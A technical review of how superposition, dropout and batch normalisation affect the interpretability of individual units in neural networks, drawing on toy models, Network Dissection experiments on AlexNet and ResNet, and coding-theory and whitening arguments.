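The model compresses n feature values, x, into a smaller number of hidden values, h = Wx, and tries to reconstruct the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction assigned to feature i. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

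Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and it falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second is the cost of interference, and it rises when directions overlap. In a purely linear model, the cost of interference always cancels the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions.

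The ReLU removes some of the interference. If two directions point away from each other, the presence of one feature pushes the estimate of the other below zero. The ReLU sets that estimate back to zero, which is correct if the other feature is absent.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden value. The network could store only the first feature and always output the average for the second. Or it could store both with opposite signs, as h = x₁ − x₂. This reconstructs both features exactly unless they are present together, in which case each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two values. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected losses are

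one feature stored: p/3 − p²/4  both stored: p²/3

When features are always present, storing one gives a quarter of the error of storing both (0.083 against 0.333). When they are present 10 per cent of the time, storing both gives about a ninth of the error of storing one (0.003 against 0.031). The errors are equal at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks of this kind also switched abruptly between the two solutions as features became rarer or their relative importance changed.

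The number of features a layer can represent also depends on how later layers decode them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses the same two-feature case. As the features become rarer, a readout ending in a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that superposition depends both on features being rare and on the task tolerating small errors in them. Features that are common, or where an error would be serious, are more likely to need a separate direction. In a scene classifier, bullrings would therefore be a better candidate than sky for sharing a unit.

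A classifier with 256 units might benefit from 400 features. If a penalty forces every unit to represent one feature, the classifier must leave out at least 144 of them, and more if some units duplicate each other, as dropout encourages. A wider layer would avoid this loss, but a regulariser cannot change the architecture.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real classifiers, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their toy model has to reconstruct every feature, whereas a classifier needs only what separates its classes. The model's hidden layer also has no nonlinearity, so the model bears on the number of dimensions but not on whether features line up with individual units. Storing features is also easier than computing with them. For certain families of tasks on rare on/off features, Shi and colleagues report a theoretical result that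 a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store the answers. A working layer may therefore hold fewer features than the storage argument suggests.

The evidence for a conflict is more direct in language models, where performance means prediction loss. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews work that found purely monosemantic models infeasible because the loss became too high. It also cites experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers had units dedicated to high-level features. The pressure to share units therefore seems to differ even between layers of the same model.

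### Mixed units by chance

Polysemantic units can also appear in a layer that has more units than features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the random initial weights. By chance, one unit starts out slightly more correlated with dogs than the others, and training strengthens that link. If something also pushes the network towards sparse activity, that unit becomes the only one to represent dogs. If the same unit also started with the strongest link to aeroplanes, it can end up representing both, even if the unit next to it represents nothing.

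Their toy network resembles Elhage's, with an L1 penalty on the hidden activity to make it sparse. With n features and m units, the chance that two given features start out strongest at the same unit is 1/m. In half of those cases the two links have the same sign, so the features interfere and training separates them. In the other half the signs are opposite, and the unit goes up for dogs and down for aeroplanes. The final ReLU removes the negative signal, so sharing costs nothing and the unit remains mixed. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, which gives

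expected number of mixed units ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 units and about four in a layer of 4,096. The number of mixed units in networks trained across this range matched the formula fairly closely.

Two simplifications probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a classifier. Each training input contained only one feature, so the network was never penalised for confusing a dog with an aeroplane in the same picture. The hidden units could also take negative values. In most classifiers a ReLU would set these to zero, so a unit could not use positive values for dogs and negative values for aeroplanes. An early lead could still be hard to reverse in a classifier, but the formula would not hold.

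*What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents this account as compatible with the capacity argument, and a real layer could have both kinds of mixed unit. The difference matters for a regulariser because separating features that share a unit for lack of space either lowers accuracy or requires a wider layer, while separating features that share one by accident should do neither, since idle units are available. Zhao and colleagues mention toy-model experiments in which getting the network to reach a different minimum of the loss made its units more monosemantic, which would make sense if some mixing is an accident of training. Inspecting a unit cannot show which cause is responsible, since a rotation alone also produces polysemantic units.

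Lecomte's result is also a warning about penalties, because the L1 term in the toy network both aligns features with units and leaves some units mixed. Without the term, the hidden layer could be rotated freely, and its units would have no special status. But the term also concentrates each feature in a single unit, which is how two features come to share a unit.

### Evidence that the two goals can go together

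Widening a layer should reduce mixing on either account, because it adds room and makes accidental sharing less likely. The AlexNet with a tripled conv5 gained many detectors but lost a little accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with every convolutional layer except the first tripled. This version appears to have improved both accuracy and interpretability, since it was about 0.5 points more accurate than the standard AlexNet and had more unique detectors in all its convolutional layers.

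This result came from a bigger network, not from a regulariser. Both versions also lacked AlexNet's fully connected layers, so width was not the only change. More units give more chances to match a concept, but if that alone explained the result, the number of concepts matched would have kept rising beyond 768 units, and it hardly rose. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require any more. If the second explanation is right, a layer of moderate width has room for every useful concept, and the capacity argument is much weaker for this task.

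The other evidence from trained classifiers is correlational. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer network trained on Places365. They extended Network Dissection by matching each unit to a logical combination of up to ten concepts. One unit matched the label "bullring" with an IoU of only 0.05, but a combination of sports fields and courts that excluded football fields raised its IoU to 0.17. The average IoU over all units rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Units with a higher IoU tended to be active on inputs that the network classified more accurately (r = 0.31).

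That correlation is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between units. It was measured using descriptions that combine concepts, and it was weaker for shorter descriptions, which are closer to what this report calls an interpretable unit. It also does not show that clear units make a network accurate. Some scenes may contain distinctive objects that are easy to label and also help the network classify the scene. A swimming-pool unit would then have a high IoU and be active on images the network gets right, even if its clarity contributed nothing to accuracy.

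Mu and Andreas found the opposite in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The better a simple rule described a unit, the less accurate the model was when that unit was active (r = −0.60). Many of the clearly described units had learned shortcuts. Some were active when the second sentence contained a word such as "sleeping" or "nobody", which often goes with a contradiction in the training data. These units are easy to describe because they follow rules that are too simple for the task. A penalty that rewarded clear descriptions in such a model could strengthen the units that cause mistakes. The sign of the correlation evidently depends on whether the concepts used to describe the units are the ones the task requires.

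Comparisons between whole networks are also inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues took features from the last convolutional layer of several networks and used them to classify other image collections. Networks with more unique object detectors generally classified better, but networks trained with labels formed one cluster and those trained without labels another, so the type of training may explain both the detectors and the performance. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually had less interpretable components. In contrast, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that, among six vision models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to get lower interpretability scores from people, with rank correlations between −0.48 and −0.60. None was significant, but a rank correlation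 across six models must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) also tested people, using synthetic images made to illustrate what a unit responds to, and found few significant differences between models. The networks in all these studies differ in many ways besides accuracy, and none of the comparisons can show what a regulariser would do.

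*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026) goes further by controlling the data and tracking how training changes the units. It uses clustered synthetic inputs, and the number to be predicted depends on a different direction in each cluster. The task is regression with a mean squared error loss, so there is no classification accuracy. The networks have one hidden layer of 4,096 units, receive no cluster labels, and have no built-in mechanism for sending inputs to different units.

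Some units still became specialised, which the study defines as having weights almost entirely in the directions that belong to one cluster. With 25 clusters and ReLU units, about 16 per cent of the active units were specialised, compared with none when the researchers randomised the weight directions. About two-thirds of the specialised units, or roughly a tenth of all active units, were also largely monosemantic, meaning that they got more than half of their activation energy from their own cluster. In a harder setting with 50 clusters and overlapping directions, 22 per cent of the active units were specialised, and nearly all of those were largely monosemantic. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, 75 per cent were specialised in the harder setting, but only 65 per cent of those were largely monosemantic.

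A theorem in the same paper helps explain why. For a simplified version of the task and sufficiently small initial weights, almost every random start leads each unit to line up with one cluster early in training. The proof uses squared error alone, without a penalty. The theorem covers only the direction of the weights, so it does not guarantee that a unit stays inactive for other clusters.

The networks also predicted well. With one or two clusters, they did about as well as a rival method that learns a single set of important directions for all the data, and with more clusters they did better. So on this task, the same training produced both specialised units and good predictions. But the comparison is between two kinds of model, not between networks with more and less specialised units, so it cannot show that specialisation caused the better predictions. The setting is also unusually favourable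 to readable units. Even in the largest single-direction task, the network had 4,096 units for 50 clusters and 50 predictive directions, so clusters and directions did not have to share units for lack of room.

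## What does dropout do to individual units?

In the most direct test on an image classifier, dropout made individual units less clear. This is surprising because Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to prevent units from being helpful only alongside several specific others, and a unit that is useful by itself seems like one that a person could name. Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on which layer has the dropout and how much spare capacity that layer has.

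### Dropout at the last convolutional layer

Zhou and colleagues started from an AlexNet trained on Places, with dropout in its first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. To train a variant, they also switched off a random half of the 256 feature maps in conv5 for each batch.

To measure how much each unit mattered to particular classes, they ablated one unit at a time and recorded the largest accuracy loss in any class. In the plain network, the largest of these losses at conv5 was 50 per cent, and more than half of the units caused a loss above 10 per cent in at least one class. Channel dropout made the losses much smaller for all units in conv5 but larger in conv4, the layer below, an increase the researchers describe as compensation.

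The ablations alone do not show that the units became harder to read. If four units all detected beds, ablating one would hardly affect recognition of bedrooms, even if each detected beds very well. Channel dropout trains the network to work despite such losses. The second measurement, Network Dissection, is more informative because it involves no ablation. It found far fewer interpretable units in conv5. Clean copies of the same detector would not lower that number unless the count included each concept only once. Zhou's group published the result as a histogram. They appear to have trained one network of each kind, so it is unclear how much the count varies between training runs.

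Accuracy also fell by 2 per cent, so channel dropout made the network both less interpretable and less accurate. But the experiment tested only one dropout rate, 50 per cent, in a network that already used dropout elsewhere. A lower rate might have improved accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show how interpretable the units would then have been.

### Dropout in the fully connected layers

The longer Network Dissection paper reports a different outcome. Zhou and colleagues removed dropout from the fully connected layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a related dataset with 205 kinds of scene. Accuracy fell from about 50.0 to 49.2 per cent. Three retrained copies of the original network all stayed close to 50.0 per cent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the comparison included only one network without dropout. That network had more texture detectors and fewer object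 detectors than the original.

Human raters had accepted far more of Network Dissection's object labels than its texture labels, so the loss of object detectors probably made the layer harder to interpret. Compared with training without it, dropout in the fully connected layers raised accuracy and favoured object detectors, whose labels were more trustworthy. This is closer to a joint gain in accuracy and interpretability than any result in the conv5 experiment, but it does not demonstrate one, because a shift from textures to objects is not the same as an increase in interpretable units.

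The two results may differ because of where dropout is applied. Dropout at conv5 removes the units that Network Dissection scores, so training favours spreading information among them. Dropout at fc6 leaves every conv5 unit in place and removes units that take input from conv5. Conv5 is then directly below the lowest layer with dropout. Conv4 was in that position in the 2018 experiment, and its units became more important to individual classes.

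This explanation is an inference, because neither experiment moved dropout between layers while scoring the same units, and the two used different versions of Places. The conv4 evidence is also about accuracy on classes, so it does not show that conv4 units matched more concepts.

Some independent evidence suggests that dropout affects layers differently. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) compares pairs of small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but only one had 50 per cent dropout. The paper measures total correlation, which is 0 if a layer's units vary independently and rises as they share more information. Over ten pairs with two hidden layers, dropout raised total correlation from 51.9 to 98.1 in the second layer but lowered it from 31.2 to 27.2 in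 the first. With three hidden layers, it rose from 76.1 to 162.4 in the last layer and again fell slightly in the first.

The paper suggests this is because the first layer detects basic patterns, such as clusters of pixels, which gain little from being spread out, while later layers have useful features worth duplicating. The figures come from one group of similar test images, mainly fours and nines. They measure redundancy, which can rise whether or not individual units are interpretable.

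### Why dropout encourages copies

If one unit holds a feature, 50 per cent dropout removes that feature from half of the training examples. If k units hold separate copies, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. Each extra copy uses a unit that could have held another feature:

| Copies of each feature | Chance that at least one survives | Features that fit in 256 units |
|---|---|---|
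| 1 | 50% | 256 |
| 2 | 75% | 128 |
| 4 | 94% | 64 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 32 |

Copies of a feature also make its signal steadier. Suppose the next layer adds up k copies, each with 1/k of the total weight. At 50 per cent dropout, the standard deviation of the sum is 1/√k of its mean, which is 100 per cent for one copy, 50 per cent for four and 25 per cent for 16. Further copies therefore reduce the noise even when the feature is already almost certain to survive.

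With four copies of everything, a layer like conv5 has room for 64 features. A network that needs more than 64 to distinguish 365 kinds of scene must either do without some of them or let features share units. The amount of sharing follows from a simple count:

features per unit = features × units per feature / units in the layer

To keep 256 features with four units each in a layer of 256 units, the average unit has to take part in 256 × 4 / 256 = 4 features. If those features are unrelated, the unit is polysemantic.

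Sharing can also protect features more cheaply than copying. Let a be 1 if an image contains a dog and 0 if not, and let b be the same for cars. Suppose three units hold

a, b and a + 2b

A layer can have one unit that responds to dogs, one that responds to cars and a third that responds to both. If dropout removes any one of them, the other two still identify what is in the image. When a dog and a car are both present, the units output 1, 1 and 3. If the first is dropped, the next layer receives 0, 1 and 3, and the third value can only be 3 if there is a dog. Without the unit that responds to both, the layer would need four units, two for dogs and two for cars, to survive the loss of any one.

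### The coding-theory account

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, develop this idea mathematically. They treat each layer as a noisy channel, like a telephone line that loses part of every message. Let C be the amount of information a layer could carry without dropout, D the fraction of units dropped, and N the number of successive layers with dropout. If the network stores information as densely as possible, with no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of whatever reaches it. If the network uses error correction, meaning that it stores enough redundant information to restore what dropout removes, the loss does not build up from layer to layer:

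no error correction: C(1 − D)ᴺ  with error correction: C(1 − D)

With 50 per cent dropout in three layers, the first formula gives 12.5 per cent of C and the second gives 50 per cent. By the second formula, 256 units could at best carry as much information as 128 units without dropout. If each feature is copied across four units, the 256 units can represent only 64 features, and each feature still disappears 6 per cent of the time, when all four copies are dropped. Training may therefore favour mixtures of features, such as a + 2b, over plain copies when the network has to use its units efficiently.

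Marshall and Kirchner conclude that dropout discourages a monosemantic code, because dropping a unit removes its feature. It also discourages the densest forms of superposition, which have no redundancy to compensate for a dropped unit. They expect the network to learn a code between these two, with features spread over overlapping sets of units.

They looked for signs of this in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, built from an 18-layer ResNet and trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they found the directions in which its activity varied most and measured the variance along each one. At higher dropout rates, the variance generally fell faster from one direction to the next, so a few directions accounted for most of the variance, as in a redundant code. In the middle and late layers, higher dropout also produced a step-like drop in variance, which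 is typical of error-correcting codes. The early layers had no such step, in line with the MNIST result.

These measurements support the claim about redundancy but cannot show what happened to individual units. Rotating a layer leaves all of these variances unchanged, even though it can remove most of the layer's concept detectors. A layer with 64 features and four clean copies of each would also have a sharp step, because only 64 of its 256 directions would vary. Marshall and Kirchner did not count interpretable units, so the strongest evidence that redundancy produces mixed units rather than clean copies is still the fall in detectors at AlexNet's conv5.

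### Fewer features, more mixed units

If dropout makes units more polysemantic, it might seem that it must also increase superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a decrease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activity and computed each feature's share of the total. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H is the entropy of these shares

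If four features have equal shares of the activity, F = 4. If one has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units. Several units that always respond together can count as a single feature, so clean copies of a unit do not necessarily raise F.

The small networks, with hidden layers of 16 to 128 units, had to solve three artificial tasks, each of which was to decide whether four input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90 per cent, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 per cent. Narrow networks lost features sharply, while wide ones were less sensitive to dropout. Bereska and colleagues propose that redundant encoding uses up capacity, so the network discards its less essential features.

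They call the finding preliminary. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some of the missing features may have belonged to tasks that the network no longer solved. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would help to separate the two explanations.

The count from the previous example shows how a layer can have fewer features and more polysemantic units at once. Suppose that without dropout, a layer of 256 units holds 256 features, each in its own unit. With dropout, it holds only 128 features, each spread over four units. The average unit then takes part in 128 × 4 / 256 = 2 features instead of one.

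The layer in this example has more units than features, so its units are polysemantic for some reason other than a lack of room for separate directions. A method that lowers a superposition score may therefore leave the units just as polysemantic, or make them more so. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each possible cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model.

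Two online posts report tests of dropout in toy models like the one Elhage's group used. *Superposition and dropout* found that dropout generally reduced superposition, in agreement with Bereska and colleagues. The exception was a model whose features differed in importance and were often present.

The other post, *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output*, is about the axes of the toy model's hidden layer. Rotating the layer normally doesn't change the output. Dropout makes the axes matter because it removes individual units, and rotating the layer changes which combinations of features are lost. That could favour one feature per unit, or it could equally favour spreading every feature over several units.

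### When there is room for clean copies

Dropout increased the number of clearly selective units in one set of experiments, reported in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018). The networks had one hidden layer and were trained to sort artificial 500-bit patterns into ten classes. A hidden unit counted as selective only if its activity for every member of one class was separate from its activity for all other patterns. This criterion is much stricter than requiring a high score on the class selectivity index, which compares averages.

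Without dropout, the networks had 18.4 such units on average. The average was 16.1 at 20 per cent dropout, 20.7 at 50 per cent, 34.5 at 70 per cent and 73.8 at 90 per cent. Each average covers more than 200 trained networks, so the small differences at the lower rates are probably real. However, the large increase came only at rates that people rarely use.

Gale and colleagues' explanation also relies on redundancy. At 20 per cent dropout, a feature spread evenly over the layer loses about a fifth of its signal every time, whereas a feature in a single unit is unaffected 80 per cent of the time, and duplicate units can cover the remaining cases. With 73.8 selective units for ten classes, at least some classes must have had several.

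Redundancy may produce clean copies when a layer has units to spare and mixed units when it doesn't. Distinguishing ten classes leaves plenty of units for duplicates, while AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units to help distinguish 365 scenes. This too is an inference, but it fits the finding that dropout removed fewer features from Bereska's wider networks.

There is also reason to doubt that the increase would carry over to ordinary classifiers. Gale's networks represented each class by a pattern over 50 output units. With one output unit per class, as image classifiers normally have, very few selective units remained, although that comparison did not use dropout. Every network also reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the extra selective units came with better accuracy.

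If networks copy features, training with dropout does not reward more copies than the dropout rate requires. A feature with four copies has a 94 per cent chance of surviving 50 per cent dropout, but only a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of surviving if 90 per cent of the units are later ablated at random. Morcos and colleagues reasoned similarly that dropout should protect a network against ablation up to the fraction dropped in training, but not beyond it.

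The experiment used MNIST with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Some networks trained on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Both kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to lose accuracy, while those trained on correct labels kept much more of it, and about the same amount at all three dropout rates.

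So the predicted limit appeared clearly only in networks that had memorised their data. The extra robustness of the other networks probably came from learning real patterns in the digits, since a higher dropout rate did not increase it. In either case, dropout encourages enough redundancy for a network to tolerate the removal of units during training, but does not stop it from relying on particular units.

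### Old and small networks

Only the two AlexNet experiments counted concept detectors in a classifier of natural photographs, and AlexNet dates from 2012. The evidence about mechanisms comes from digit classifiers, artificial patterns, toy models and one image autoencoder. No one appears to have published a repeat of the conv5 test on a current image classifier.

Dropout in the last convolutional layer of a standard 50-layer ResNet might produce more duplicates and less mixing than in AlexNet, because that layer has 2,048 units, enough for four separate copies of 512 features. The ResNet also uses batch normalisation throughout, which itself affects units, so a repeat of the experiment would need to vary dropout and batch normalisation separately.

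## What does batch normalisation do to individual units?

When Zhou's group added batch normalisation to an AlexNet trained on scenes, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but individual units became harder to interpret. The cause is uncertain. The group suggested that batch normalisation lets a layer's axes rotate during training, but this explanation fits poorly with how the method works. The two architectures with the most concept detectors in the same group's comparison both used batch normalisation throughout.

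### Fewer detectors and less selective units

Zhou and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests for the longer Network Dissection paper. They added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Accuracy rose from about 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, while the number of detectors fell markedly. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the fall, because three retrained copies of the plain network had similar numbers of detectors to one another. But the comparison included only one network with batch normalisation.

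In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on Places365. In every layer they compared, ablating a single unit did less damage to the worst-affected class in the batch-normalised network. As with channel dropout, the cause could be duplicate units rather than unclear ones. They ran Network Dissection on the dropout network but not the batch-normalised one, so the evidence about concepts in batch-normalised networks comes from the Places205 test.

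Morcos and colleagues trained eight networks with 11 convolutional layers each on CIFAR-10, using batch normalisation in four of them. Batch normalisation substantially lowered the class selectivity of the feature maps but raised their mutual information with the classes. The networks with batch normalisation also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers ablated feature maps one after another in random order.

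A unit can have lower selectivity and still have higher mutual information with the class. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, all equally common. A unit that is active for every frog and nothing else has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is equally active for all six animals and inactive for vehicles has a selectivity of 0.29 but carries 0.97 bits, because it divides the images more evenly.

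The animal unit is as easy to name as the frog unit, so units can become less selective without becoming less interpretable. But a unit active for six unrelated classes would get the same two scores as the animal unit. Morcos and colleagues measured responses to classes rather than concepts, so their results cannot show which kind of unit batch normalisation produced. The loss of detectors on Places205 is better evidence that units became harder to interpret.

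In *Functional Network*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) studied fully connected networks by linking units with strongly correlated activity in a graph. Batch normalisation shortened the paths between units but lowered the graph's fault tolerance, which the researchers connect with weaker resistance to adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. This complicates but does not contradict the ablation finding from Morcos's group, who removed units from convolutional networks and measured accuracy. Both results concern how units work together, not what an individual unit responds to.

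### Does batch normalisation let the axes rotate?

Zhou and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation causes the loss of detectors because it "whitens" the activity of each layer, which removes differences in scale and lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. The result might resemble their rotation experiment, in which a layer lost most of its detectors but none of its information.

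Whitening has an exact meaning, and batch normalisation does only part of it. Let x be the list of a layer's values for one input and μ the list of their means over the batch. Leaving out the small constant ε and the learned scale and shift, the two operations are

batch normalisation: x̂ = S^(−1/2) (x − μ)

whitening: x̂ = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of every unit and the covariance of every pair. S keeps the variances and sets the covariances to zero. Batch normalisation therefore gives each unit a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while whitening also removes the correlations between units.

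Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit separately, so it does not change the correlations between units. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to beds and another that responds to pillows, and their values have a correlation of 0.9. After batch normalisation each unit has a variance of 1, but the correlation is still 0.9. Whitening would reduce it to 0. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* that if two units are almost perfectly correlated, batch normalisation barely improves the conditioning of their covariance matrix, meaning how evenly the variance is spread over directions.

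Whitened activity has the same variance in every direction, so it stays white when rotated, and the variances give no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. The variance of the batch-normalised bed and pillow units, however, depends on direction. Rotating them by 45 degrees produces one value proportional to bed plus pillow, with a variance of 1.9, and another proportional to bed minus pillow, with a variance of 0.1. Batch normalisation would rescale both variances to 1, which changes the pattern of activity that the next layer receives. The result therefore depends on whether the units are normalised before or after rotation.

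*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) makes the general point that batch normalisation treats the units' own axes as special, even in a network whose activation function treats all directions alike. On this account, batch normalisation should make a layer's axes matter more. Zhou and colleagues suggested the opposite, but their claim is about how the weights change during training, and the batch normalisation formula alone cannot rule it out.

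Full whitening, unlike batch normalisation, can move the axes between training steps. The whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2) is not unique, because any rotation of a whitened layer is also whitened. PCA whitening, a standard choice, uses the directions in which the batch varies most as the new axes, ordered by variance. Suppose two directions have variances of 1.1 and 1.0 in one batch, and 1.0 and 1.1 in the next. The axes then swap places, and an image represented as (2, 5) in one training step becomes (5, 2) in the next, apart from small changes of scale. Huang and colleagues call this stochastic axis swapping.

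In fully connected networks with 100 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST, PCA whitening made training much worse than no whitening, and a four-layer network using it did little better than random guessing. ZCA whitening, which rotates the whitened values back towards the original axes, improved training compared with no whitening. It also outperformed ordinary batch normalisation in both training speed and accuracy, including for residual networks (ResNets) on ImageNet.

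Networks evidently can't learn well when their axes jump between training steps. Batch normalisation usually makes learning faster, so it cannot be causing such jumps. It could still cause a slow drift, because later layers could adjust as the axes moved. Bird gives a reason to expect drift, which is that the weights on either side of a layer can take any orientation, so training may keep changing the axes along which batch normalisation measures variance, at least until the weights settle. Bird offers no experiment to test this argument, and mainly discusses networks with unusual activation functions. In an ordinary network, the ReLU also limits how far the axes can rotate without changing what the layer computes.

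Tests on trained networks rule out the strongest version of the rotation explanation, that batch normalisation scrambles the axes completely. If it did, rotating them again would make no difference. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that a normal 50-layer ResNet, which uses batch normalisation throughout, lost interpretable units when the researchers rotated a layer. In the 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues found that individual units in an 18-layer ResNet mattered more to particular classes than random directions did. The axes of these networks are therefore not arbitrary, though a partial rotation could still have removed some detectors.

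The 2022 paper also suggests that the activation function is the main reason concepts line up with units. It tested a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional architecture, at layers with no activation function. Rotation no longer reduced the number of interpretable units, but these models had far fewer to begin with. If the modified ResNet kept its batch normalisation, standardising each unit was not enough to align concepts with units.

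The whitening explanation may still hold in a more limited form. Rotating the bed and pillow units by 45 degrees makes them uncorrelated, so batch normalisation applied afterwards whitens them completely. More generally, *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) shows that batch normalisation never lowers isometry, a measure of how evenly a batch's activity is spread over all directions. Unless the activity is already orthogonal, there is some rotation after which batch normalisation raises isometry.

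Training might therefore drift towards uncorrelated axes if they make learning easier. In the example, these would be "beds and pillows together" and "beds rather than pillows", which are harder to match to a single label than the original two. This is an inference from the mathematics, and the sources discussed here do not test it. Researchers could test it by looking for a rotation of a batch-normalised layer that restores the missing detectors. Finding one would support the explanation. If they found none, that would suggest the network had learned different features.

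Even if this explanation were right, whitening need not make units unreadable. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces batch normalisation with a layer that whitens the activity and then rotates it, which keeps it white, to align the axes with chosen concepts.

### Centring as another explanation

Batch normalisation might also make units less selective by making them active on more inputs. It usually acts just before the ReLU. Without it, a unit's values at that point can be mostly negative, so only a few inputs activate the unit. Batch normalisation sets the average value to β, a learned shift that normally starts at 0. When β is 0, a unit whose values follow a bell curve is active at half of all locations.

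The following unit responds most to frogs. For simplicity, every image in a class produces the same value.

| | Frogs | Five other animal classes | Four vehicle classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the ReLU | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Activity without centring | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value after subtracting the mean (−2) | 7 | 1 | −3 |
| Activity with centring | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Centring lowers the unit's selectivity from 1 to 0.85, because the other animals now activate it weakly. It also raises the mutual information from 0.47 to 1.36 bits, because the activity now separates frogs, other animals and vehicles. Dividing by the standard deviation changes neither score. In this example, centring alone reproduces both changes that Morcos and colleagues found in their feature maps.

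The networks trained without batch normalisation had many highly selective feature maps and some dead ones. If many units had mostly negative values before the ReLU, that would explain both, since a unit is selective when few inputs activate it and dead when none do. But the pattern doesn't test this explanation, and the link between centring and selectivity is still a conjecture.

The network can also undo the centring by learning a negative β. If the values follow a normal distribution and the learned scale is γ, the unit is active at 16 per cent of locations when β = −γ and at about 2 per cent when β = −2γ. The explanation therefore requires β to stay fairly close to 0 during training. Researchers could check this in existing networks by reading β and γ and counting how often each unit is active.

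Centring explains the lost detectors less well, because subtracting a constant does not change where a unit is most active, as long as the unit is active there before and after the subtraction. The frog unit in the table would keep the same mask and therefore the same label.

Centring could still reduce the number of detectors indirectly, by changing what units learn. A ReLU unit passes back no learning signal on inputs that leave it inactive, so without centring, only images of frogs would change the frog unit's weights. Centring would allow images of other animals to change them too, and the unit might come to respond strongly to a mixture of animals. This is plausible but even more speculative than the effect on selectivity.

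The noise that batch normalisation adds during training is another possible cause. A network could average out some of this noise by spreading a concept over several units, as with dropout, which would help to explain why Morcos's networks tolerated ablation. If noise were responsible, larger batches should give clearer units, because they estimate the mean and variance more precisely. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 independent images makes the error in the mean about 2.8 times smaller. A rotation or centring effect need not depend on batch size in this way.

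### Why do ResNet and DenseNet have so many detectors?

Zhou and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation throughout, while the original versions of the other three do not. This looks like the opposite of the AlexNet result, since the architectures with batch normalisation came first.

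However, these architectures differ in much more than batch normalisation. The group tested a 152-layer ResNet and a 161-layer DenseNet, while VGG had 16 layers and AlexNet had eight. They found that detectors for objects and scenes became more common in higher layers, and suggested that depth helps a network represent complex concepts. Depth cannot be the only cause, because GoogLeNet has 22 layers but had fewer detectors than VGG.

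ResNet also benefits from its width. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, compared with 512 in VGG and 256 in AlexNet, so it has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues list this as a possible bias in their measure.

VGG had the most unique detectors per unit, but that ratio favours smaller layers, whereas the raw count favours larger ones. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, a layer of 2,048 units could have at most 0.58 unique detectors per unit, while a layer of 512 could reach 1. The number of detectors also levelled off in the widened AlexNets, so the ratio probably falls as layers grow.

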